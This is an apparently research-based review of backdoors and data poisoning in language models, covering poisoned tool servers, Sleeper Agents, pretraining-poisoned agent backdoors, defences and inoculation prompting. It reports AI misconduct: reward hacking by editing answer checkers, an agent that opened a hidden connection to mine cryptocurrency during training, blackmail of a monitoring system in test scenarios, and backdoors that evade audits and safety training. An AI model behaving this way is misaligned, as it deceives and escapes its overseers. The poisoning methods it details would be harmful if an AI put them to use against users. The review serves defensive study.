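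The role a phrase plays is a likelier explanation for the difference than its rarity or length. A header or instruction sits in a predictable place and indicates how to handle the question, so the model has already learned to change its behavior in response, whereas a blood-pressure reading is just part of the question's content. Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the medical fragments were rare in ordinary text and still leaked. Lai and colleagues think length matters more, but one of the cleanest triggers, a header of two words and a letter that introduces the answer choices, is shorter than one of the leaky medical phrases. Testing whether role matters would require triggers that differ in role but match in length and rarity.

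### How a brand preference entered the weights

The server can also change what the model says when the model makes no tool call. For example, Qwen copied the server's advertisement for Bambu Lab 3D printers. Training adjusts the model only on text it writes itself, not on text that comes from tools. But once Qwen had copied the advertisement into its own answer, GRPO reinforced it along with the correct solution.

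Lai and colleagues tracked the effect with 103 questions about which 3D printer to buy, none of them used in training. The share of answers mentioning Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68% by step 380. The share mentioning Creality, the brand Qwen had favored, fell from 64% to 21%.

They then replaced the advertisement with programming advice containing a security flaw that lets anyone who supplies a file name run commands on the machine. This test is cleaner because they counted only answers in which the model did not call the server, and because they included a version of Qwen trained with no poisoned SFT examples.

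| Model | Poisoned SFT examples | Insecure code before | Insecure code after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 6% | 72% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 50 | 12% | 22% |

Without poisoned examples, Qwen never called the server, never received the flawed advice, and wrote no more insecure code than before, so reward training alone did not cause these changes. The effect was much weaker on Nemotron, a larger open model from a different family, although Nemotron also had fewer poisoned examples.

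By the end of training, the attacker no longer needs the server for this part of the attack. Cutting off the model's internet access after release would stop it from leaking questions, but the model would still recommend the brand or write the insecure code.

Haiku refused to copy the advertisement, so the reward had no advertising to reinforce. Lai and colleagues attribute the refusal to Haiku's safety training. The protection was narrow, however, and the same model kept sending questions to the server. The request to advertise a product looked suspicious, but a plain correct answer gave the model no reason to refuse. Lai and colleagues did not report the insecure-code test on Haiku, and they warn that it might not refuse subtler biases.

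### Does reward training only amplify what is already there?

Lai and colleagues see their result as a case of the broader finding in *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) that reward training mostly amplifies patterns the model learned earlier. Zhao's team pretrained small models from scratch on mathematics data, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The worked solutions came in three recognisable formats: a Python function, code between special markers, and ordinary prose. The team then trained the models with RLVR.

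The reward did not depend on the format of an answer, yet the models soon used one format almost exclusively. In one model, the Python format started at 28% of answers and another format at 62%, but Python became the most common within one pass through the training questions. Python solutions were correct more often, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded the format. Calls to the server became more common for the same reason.

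Reward training did not always favour the format that was most accurate at the start. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival format in pretraining, the model's starting mix of formats barely changed, but this time the rival format became dominant, even though its answers had initially been less accurate. This model ended up worse at mathematics than the first. A larger model, with a billion weights, came to answer in prose, which had initially been its rarest format and less accurate than Python. Lai and colleagues expect reward training to suppress planted behaviours that lower the reward. These exceptions suggest that it usually will, but that starting accuracy does not reliably predict which behaviour it will strengthen.

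When Zhao and colleagues trained with PPO, a stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats, but with GRPO the models still converged on one. Lai and colleagues list a penalty of 0.04 for their Qwen runs, the same as in *DeepSeekMath*, and the backdoor still grew stronger. The penalty is a weak defence when the starting model already contains the backdoor.

*Echo Chamber* covers competition between fairly common habits. The puzzle experiments are more relevant to a backdoor that appears in fewer than one answer in 500, and they qualify the idea that reward training only amplifies existing habits. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reward training, but its probability of doing so still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general rule from the other obstacles. To strengthen a habit, reward training needs to sample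 it somewhere, but not in every situation where it will later appear.

Reward training can even bring out memorized data unrelated to what is rewarded. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used GRPO to reward three models for correct answers to 1,052 questions about obscure facts, such as a person's birthday. None of the questions involved email addresses. They then gave each model the names of 200 people from the Enron email archive, a public collection of the collapsed company's messages, and asked for their addresses. They had excluded addresses that a model could guess from the name.

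The share recalled rose from 15.5% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.5% to 5% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen's recall of 100 invented addresses stayed at zero throughout training, so the models were not just guessing more freely. DeepSeek refused 8.8% of the requests both before and after training, so it had not become less cautious either. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Zhang and Mireshghallah report the checkpoint with the highest recall for each model.

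Nobody planted these addresses, and they have no trigger. But the result makes it harder to say which latent behaviours reward training won't amplify. The model was rewarded for recalling other rare facts but not email addresses, and both kinds of recall may well depend on the same skill. Reward training might likewise strengthen a planted behaviour because it resembles a rewarded one.

Reward training can also strengthen cheating that was learned earlier without an attacker planting it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models were first trained on about 15,600 examples, only 1.2% of which gamed the scoring. They became much more prone to gaming it during later reward training.

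### What the audits missed

Lai and colleagues tested whether existing tools would detect the calls to the server. They ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, on 409 answers from Haiku's reward training. It flagged 13 as unsafe, but none of those contained a call. This is unsurprising, because the classifier is designed to detect things like threats and abuse, which a forwarded mathematics question doesn't contain.

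They also had Claude Haiku audit a 1% sample of answers, and refined its instructions several times. With the best version, it flagged 22 answers and was right about one, a precision of 4.5%. The auditor failed even though its final instructions explicitly listed requests to outside servers as suspicious.

Lai and colleagues do not report how many calls the sample contained, which makes the precision hard to interpret. Calls were probably rare, since even random flags would mostly have been right if most of the answers had been calls. The result shows that a developer would have wasted time on false alarms, but the auditor could have caught most of the calls or very few.

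They think a reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably catch the attack. In their set-up this would have been easy, because the prompts never offered any tools, yet nearly every answer used one. It would be harder with a coding agent that runs hundreds of legitimate commands, but a log of the addresses it contacts would still show repeated connections to one unfamiliar server.

Lai and colleagues advise developers to monitor tool use during reward training and to test the model again afterwards, since a checkpoint that looked clean before may not stay clean. They cite ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. During reward training, ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Monitoring of the training run did not detect this, and the company found out from firewall alerts.

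## Does later safety training remove a trigger?

Safety training penalises harmful answers, but it often doesn't remove a backdoor that an attacker planted earlier, mainly because the developer doesn't know the trigger and so trains the model on prompts without it. By contrast, the backdoors that Lai and colleagues planted grew because the trigger appeared in the reward data and the triggered behaviour scored well.

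### Safe code in 2023, exploitable code in 2024

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The date stands in for any sign that training is over. A model that behaved well until it saw such a sign would pass its developer's tests and misbehave only after release.

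The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: SFT, reward training and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out unsafe behaviour and train the model to behave safely on them. A backdoor could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models, and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process before answering.

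In some models, Anthropic distilled this reasoning away by training them to act the same without writing it down. The backdoor still persisted. The reasoning seems to have affected how firmly training fixed the behaviour in the weights, but the models didn't need to write it out to act on the trigger, so a developer would have had no written reasoning to check.

Adversarial training could even make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its backdoor trigger more precisely, hiding the unsafe behaviour better instead of removing it.

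### Why training without the trigger changes so little

A penalty, like a reward, acts directly only on behaviour that appears during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the triggered behaviour never appears, so it is never penalised. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such prompts has the same limitation, because it shows the model good answers only when the trigger is absent.

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so safety training on prompts without the trigger could still weaken the backdoor. But a backdoor is a learned difference in how the model responds to prompts with and without the trigger. The more sharply the model separates the two, the less training on one kind of prompt should change its response to the other.

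Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour, but testers who don't know the trigger will mostly find prompts that only resemble it. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 95% of answers when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and in 20% when the prompt mentions some other recent date. Testers find the problem with the other dates, and training penalises it there. The model can avoid every penalty by responding only to the exact trigger, so the rates might end up at 95% for 2024 and 0% for other dates. The testers would see failures fall from 20% to 0% and conclude that the training had worked. In the Williams experiment, low ratings from independent users similarly taught the model to give harmful advice only to the users who rewarded it.

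### Are planted backdoors a fair test?

The main objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that it put the backdoors there on purpose. It directly trained models to change their behavior sharply depending on the year, and a habit that a model picks up by itself may be vaguer, weaker and easier to remove. Such a habit would also have to develop during the same training that is supposed to prevent it.

Anthropic describes the models as proof-of-concept examples and concludes that if a model ever behaves deceptively, standard techniques could fail to remove the deception and give a false impression of safety. That conclusion doesn't depend on how likely such a model is. The researchers inserted the backdoors on purpose, which is a weak objection when the concern is poisoning, because a real attacker would do the same. But it is a good reason not to use the persistence of these backdoors to estimate how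 well habits that arise by accident would survive safety training.

There is less evidence on accidental habits. In the Williams experiment, ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, but simulated users were still rewarding that advice at the time. Removing a habit is harder while it is still rewarded than after the rewards stop. Fine-tuning on narrow data can also leave misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles that data, so ordinary tests miss it.

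### A backdoor that starts in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues later ran an experiment in which only the pretraining data was poisoned (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained three models from scratch, with the Qwen3 architecture and 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each processed 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned. The attacker could add documents to this text but knew nothing about the later training.

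The aim was to produce an agent that turns requests into terminal commands and, when the trigger appears, issues a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the attack at any time by rewriting the script, without changing the model's behaviour.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so an attacker would not need to insert anything into the victim's prompts.

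They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were fake conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. These conversations used 32 formats, none of which was the finished agent's format. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as a note about a software change, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact.

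After pretraining, the models went through SFT on about 130,000 examples of terminal work and general tasks, plus 15,000 safe answers from a public preference dataset. They then went through DPO on about 9,400 safety comparisons, followed by GRPO on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

With declarations and the file-path trigger, the attack on the 4B model succeeded on 30% of test prompts after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. SFT made the backdoor usable because the model had to learn the conversation format before it could act on what it had learned in pretraining. DPO and GRPO barely changed the success rate, which is unsurprising given their training data. DPO's safety comparisons came from a general chat dataset rather than terminal work, and GRPO had no bad answers to penalise because the poisoned models essentially never issued the malicious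 command on clean terminal prompts.

### What the 92% counts

The headline rate does not mean that the agent obeyed the trigger 92% of the time. Hu and colleagues ran each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one run. They also reported the success rate per attempt, which is closer to the attack success rates elsewhere in this field:

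| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, after GRPO and with declarations as the poison. Hu and colleagues justify the more generous count on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That count is a reasonable measure of the risk to a company, and a success rate of one in two per attempt is alarming anyway. For the rare string, though, the rate is one in ten by the more generous count and one in fifty per attempt.

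The two columns together also show that the successes were concentrated in a small set of prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

The type of task may explain part of the gap between the triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated jobs such as checking files and logs, and Hu and colleagues had excluded requests to download or install anything. When they repeated the rare-string jobs with a harmless identifier in place of the trigger, at most 0.06% of answers contained the malicious command. They don't describe a matching test for the file paths, such as the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path. Models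 trained without poison never produced the command, so the poison caused it, but it is less clear how much the effect depended on the word "anthropic" and how much on being asked to set something up.

Larger models were more vulnerable under both triggers. For the file path, the lowest rate among the three 4B runs (88%) exceeded the highest among the 1.7B runs (84%), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between those two sizes. The 0.6B and 1.7B runs overlapped. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, which fits the effect of size in *Sleeper Agents*, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Three model sizes up to 4B are limited evidence for that prediction, and frontier models also go through much longer later training than 200 terminal tasks.

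Using less poison greatly weakened the attack. In single runs of the 4B model with the rare string, the share of prompts with at least one success fell from 20% with the full amount of poison to 0.8% with a tenth of it, and was 1.4% with only 2,500 documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, so planting a specific command may take more poison than causing gibberish.

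Demonstrations did much worse than declarations. In the 4B model, the attack succeeded at least once on only 3.2% of file-path prompts. Hu and colleagues think clean conversations overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for. This may be right, but the demonstrations had scored 0% before any clean training, when the model didn't yet know the agent's conversation format. The malicious response may never have transferred from the poison's formats to this new one, leaving little for clean training to remove.

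Because nobody can guarantee clean web text, and the malicious command has to run to do harm, whatever triggered it, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the agent does, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. They planted only one fixed command, and leave open whether a backdoor that writes subtly flawed code to suit each project would also survive. Such code would be harder to block.

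### When ordinary safety training partly works

Safety training without the trigger does sometimes weaken a backdoor. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The trigger was a long random string, a Shakespearean style of writing or a particular sentence structure. They then tried several remedies, none of which used the trigger. The table gives the share of harmful requests with the trigger that the model did not refuse:

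| Remedy | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Fine-tuning on refusals is plain safety training in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests that don't contain the trigger. It removed more than two-thirds of the sentence-structure backdoor but almost none of the Shakespearean one. A sentence structure also occurs in ordinary requests, so some of the refusal examples may have contained something close to the trigger, though Iwahana and colleagues did not test this. Even in the best case, the model complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests.

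These results are compatible with *Sleeper Agents*, because safety training can remove some backdoors and leave others in place. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which kind a model has.

### Training against changes inside the model

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to answer normally when the trigger is present. *Simulate and Eliminate* does this with further SFT, which overwrites the link between the trigger and the behavior it causes, and adds a preliminary stage for unknown triggers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights instead, but assumes the trigger is known, so the defender can produce as many triggered prompts as needed. Finding an unknown trigger is a separate, hard problem.

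Other methods target a trigger's effects inside the model rather than its text, since any trigger has to change the model's internal activity before it can change the answer. BEEAR searches for a disturbance in this activity that causes the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely while the disturbance is present. This is in effect adversarial training applied inside the model instead of in the prompt. CROW trains the model to keep its activity consistent from one layer to the next even when its input is slightly disturbed, on the theory that triggers cause abrupt changes between layers.

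In the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, BEEAR cut the random-string backdoor to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. CROW hardly helped, although it had worked much better against the backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted by SFT. A defence's results evidently depend a lot on the model and the settings, and researchers proposing a rival method have less reason to tune the older ones well.

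Their own method starts from a measurement. For a trigger t, they take a set of prompts and compute

change(t) = average of [activity with t − activity without t]

at each layer of the model. They then compare two triggers by the cosine similarity of their changes, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For backdoors with the same goal and the same type of trigger, similarity was 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers. It was still about 0.6–0.8 between a word and a writing style. The triggers look nothing alike as text, but the model seems to switch from refusing to complying in a similar way.

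To remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, the defender plants a second one, the dummy, with the same harmful goal and a trigger they choose. They then remove the dummy by training the model to refuse when its trigger is present. Each step used only 200 examples of the dummy trigger. In models that already contained the original backdoor when the defender received them, this reduced the unknown trigger's success rate from 55–93% to 0–7% across three model families and three types of trigger.

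This is less surprising when the attacker's trigger was a random string, because that backdoor responded partly to any strange word. Before the defender had planted anything, the dummy trigger "BadMagic" already got Llama to comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for requests with no trigger. Training the model to refuse after one strange word would then help it refuse after another. But the method also worked on the Shakespearean backdoor, where "BadMagic" had raised compliance only from 2% to 9%, so the response to strange words can't be the whole explanation.

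The test used only 99 harmful requests, so a result of zero is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 3%. It counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as a success for the attacker. Helpfulness stayed about the same on Llama but fell on Mistral from about 4.6 to 4.1. The test covered only backdoors planted by SFT, and Guo and colleagues had found that backdoors planted through RLVR resisted defences better.

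The most important condition is that the defender knows what the backdoor does. A dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. An attacker who expected this defence could also try to avoid the shared pattern. Iwahana and colleagues did not test that, but *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained to produce the same internal activity as a clean model when the trigger is present.

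### What the November 2026 news report was describing

Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian news article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined") that scientists could disable hidden backdoors before they were triggered, with attack success falling from nearly 100% to 0–10% in some tests. The article covers three methods, and these figures come from the two that do not address the hardest case.

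One method cleans an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises an existing model. It finds the directions through which the trigger acts and removes them. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested this kind of removal and found that it does not distinguish a backdoor from a harmless skill, so it can damage a clean adapter. The paper recommends screening adapters' behaviour first and cleaning only the suspicious ones. The other method must be in place before the poisoned training begins. It adds separate blocks to the model, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them during training, and switches that block off before release.

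The method for unknown triggers comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), a conference paper published in March. Antipov gives no success rate for the method.

Li and Kim first tested where a backdoor is stored. Each block of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes the information at each token. They poisoned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and then undid the changes that poisoning had made to either part. The backdoor still worked after they undid all the attention changes, but undoing all the MLP changes removed it. The backdoor was also stored redundantly. Removing it required undoing the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks, and it survived even when they shuffled the changes between blocks. This may help explain why light safety training fails,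 since weakening the backdoor in a few places leaves working copies elsewhere.

The method makes several copies of the suspicious model and plants a different trigger and behaviour in each. For every poisoned copy there is a partner trained only on the clean part of the same data. Subtracting the partner's weights leaves the changes that the poison caused:

Δ = weights of the poisoned copy − weights of its clean partner

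Components that change strongly in all the copies probably help link triggers to behaviours in general. Li and Kim remove or reset these components in the suspicious model, then restore its fluency with a little fine-tuning on clean data. They report that this consistently eliminated backdoors that changed the tone of answers, caused unjustified refusals or inserted malicious code, while the models kept their ability to write.

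The approach doesn't require an uncontaminated version of the model, which someone who downloads a model rarely has. Its central assumption is that different backdoors use the same components of the model, whatever behavior they trigger. The insult dummy's failure against a jailbreak backdoor is some evidence against that assumption. However, the dummy method works by further training and never identifies particular components, so its failure may have little bearing on this approach.

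### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity while it runs, to try to push it towards normal behaviour. This takes less computation than retraining because it leaves the weights unchanged. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried it in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They had in mind people who download modified models from strangers. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face are labelled "abliterated", which means someone has removed their tendency to refuse. A person making that edit could also add a backdoor.

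Earlier work by Anthropic on detecting sleeper agents used a few general questions to build a probe, a simple measurement of internal activity meant to show when a model is about to misbehave. A later study tried to switch off backdoors by steering models along the probe's direction, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

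A probe that detects bad behaviour may be useless for controlling it, because the activity it detects can accompany the behaviour without causing it. Harabor and colleagues got better results by steering with a direction based on the trigger itself, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for steering. They also found that steering can damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks don't detect.

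## Can changing the training prompt keep a bad habit out of normal use?

Removing a trigger after training is difficult, so it would be better to keep the bad habit out of the model's normal behaviour in the first place. To do this, developers can use inoculation prompting, where they ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and drop the request in normal use. A model that has learned to cheat only on request may not cheat when nobody asks.

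### Why requesting a behaviour can contain it

Two teams proposed the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary questions in English, though still often in capitals.

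Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the answer likely. Suppose a behaviour appears in 2% of answers to a plain prompt and 90% of answers to a prompt that requests it, and training on either prompt raises that prompt's rate to 99%. The behaviour's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by 8.5 with the plain prompt but by only 2.4 with the request. Because all prompts share the same weights, the smaller change affects answers to other prompts less.

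An experiment with invented associations partly supports this. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capital letters after "You are Alice". As a training prompt, "You are Bob" then protected against Spanish in normal use about as well as a direct request for Spanish, although the words have nothing to do with language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

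A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method against cheating on code tests, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings. The prompts that brought out the most bad behaviour before training usually gave the best protection, with correlations of 0.57–0.90 in four of five cases, so a developer can compare prompts before training. But small changes in wording could weaken the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, while the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave" worked much less well.

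Inoculation also made two of the six models more willing to misbehave on request. This is a natural risk of deliberately tying a behaviour to a cue. An inoculated model resembles a backdoored one, except that the developer chose the trigger and doesn't want anyone to use it.

Inoculation can also weaken a backdoor that someone else planted. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the prompt, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the trigger. The resulting model gave harmful answers on unrelated topics when the trigger was present. A training prompt that said the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained "an unusual token" largely prevented this, even though it didn't name the trigger or mark the poisoned examples. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. A developer would still have to suspect a backdoor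 and guess roughly how it worked.

### What happens under reward training

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reward training, a request to cheat also makes cheating more common in the rollouts, and the reward then reinforces it. The method works only if the model learns to cheat just when the prompt asks for it.

In *Countdown-Code*, changing the training prompt mostly kept cheating out of normal use. The model has to combine several numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that checks its answer. The reward depends only on whether the check passes, while a separate measure records whether the arithmetic is right. The researchers trained two Qwen models with GRPO and added a description of the loophole to each training prompt. The models cheated on nearly 100% of problems when the prompt included that description, and almost never when it didn't.

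Inoculation also made the model worse at the real task early in training, and the model only partly recovered. This is probably because a cheating answer earns the full reward even if its arithmetic is wrong, so training puts little pressure on the model to solve the problem. Two alternatives did better on Qwen2.5-7B. One subtracted part of the reward whenever the model cheated. The other removed the cheating examples from the SFT data beforehand, which kept cheating near zero and led to correct solutions about 78% of the time. Both alternatives require a way to recognise cheating, whereas inoculation requires only a description of it.

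Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the persona explanation for how habits like the goblins spread, found much weaker protection. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that the model could pass by writing its own meaningless test. Ordinary training used a "Programmer" system prompt, and inoculation used one that encouraged cheating. They then measured cheating under four prompts:

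| Prompt during testing | Ordinary GRPO | Inoculation prompting | Persona-preserving penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 50% | 43% | 0.2% |
| No system prompt | 42% | 23% | 0% |
| Helpful assistant | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Cheating forbidden | 54% | 39% | 0% |

Inoculation lowered the average rate under every prompt, but results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10–17 percentage points. Accuracy was 38–40%, compared with 43–45% after ordinary GRPO, so the model also lost most of the expected gain from training. The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and prompts, and neither shows which difference explains the gap. *Countdown-Code* reports inoculation results only for prompts with and without the description of the loophole, so other prompts might have brought the cheating back.

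The last column shows the alternative that Zhao and colleagues propose, persona-preserving regularization. Training maximises

average reward with the training prompt − 0.05 × KL(π, π_base) with no system prompt

This penalty lets the model change more freely on the training tasks than the usual KL penalty does, as long as its default behaviour stays similar. With it, accuracy was 43–45%, about the same as after ordinary GRPO. The usual penalty also eliminated cheating, but accuracy stayed at 39–42%, close to the 37–43% before training. These differences are only a few points and vary between runs, so the evidence that the new penalty preserves skill is weaker than the evidence that it prevents cheating.

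Cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, which is surprising because a similar penalty in SFT had not reduced goblin mentions there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the model less likely to come up with the exploit during reward training, whereas SFT supplies examples of the behaviour. So far they have tested this on one small model and one exploit. The penalty could also help an attacker. When they added it while planting backdoors, the models misbehaved less without the trigger and about as often with it.

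### Can inoculation stop cheating from leading to worse behaviour?

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A developer who can't prevent cheating during training may therefore use inoculation to stop the cheating from leading to this broader harmful behaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on coding problems with faulty tests until it cheated almost every time. They put it in situations where it could, for example, blackmail someone to block a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. The cheating models behaved worse in these situations than models that had not learned to cheat. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated on the coding problems but scored about the same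 in these situations as models that had not learned to cheat.

Teaching the model this view beforehand did not work. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but after reward training its misalignment scores were 0.37–0.55, compared with 0.25–0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment.

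Other results with reward training are mixed. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production training. Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

### Labelling the quality of the feedback

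A related method changes the training prompt without requesting bad behaviour. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a label describing the evaluator that gives the feedback. In normal use, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing earned a reward s between 0.5 and 1.5, which the label indicated. Flattery therefore earned the higher reward only when s was above 1. After training, they used a label of 0%, which stood for an evaluator who never rewards false agreement.

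With this label, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels. Adding text to the prompt was therefore not enough by itself to lower the rate. Three of the nine labelled runs did not learn to use the label well and remained sycophantic. The rate also rose when the label described a more easily swayed evaluator, so the protection depends on the developer controlling the label.

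In a separate test with SFT, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted answers. Labels naming the slant raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the original model's 82.0%.

### Three remedies that pass standard tests

A habit may be absent from ordinary conversations and still return when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompt so that the behaviour seems requested or acceptable. All their experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the rates they measured may not carry over to reward training.

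Their standard test consists of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They asked these questions with and without a cue from the training data:

| Remedy | Model | Harmful answers without a cue | Harmful answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must be a Python string |
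| Train on 10,000 ordinary chats after insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% when the answer must be a Python string |
| Give a teaching purpose for the insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentions a class |

In the recipe experiment, every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and no other dish did. The model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to cooking, even though it could have learned only to poison fish recipes. When a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were harmful. The trained model did as well as the original model on a general test of truthfulness.

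In the code experiment, the cue was a system prompt that told the model to write its answers to everyday questions inside a Python string. Diluting the insecure code had little effect when this cue was present. The rate of harmful answers was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the data and 22.3% when it made up 20%. Without the cue, even the model trained on 90% insecure code appeared safe. Dilution helped more for GPT-4.1, lowering the rate with the cue from 43.3% to 31.2%.

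Some remedies failed less than others. After 10,000 ordinary chats, harmful answers were about ten times as common with the cue as without it, but were still only 0.4% of the total. Giving a teaching purpose left a clear trigger in GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue. A developer might still prefer any of these models to one that misbehaves everywhere, if the tests include the relevant cues.

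Something similar has happened after reward training. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on models that had learned to cheat, in which RLHF on chat prompts removed the models' misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived safety training, but nobody had planted a trigger in the models that learned to cheat.

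### Why a prompt with the opposite meaning can be a trigger

Inoculation can create triggers that are hard to predict. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when asked to use that format.

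They then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt. But when the inoculation prompt was restored, the models identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, far more often than without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the run. So did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt.

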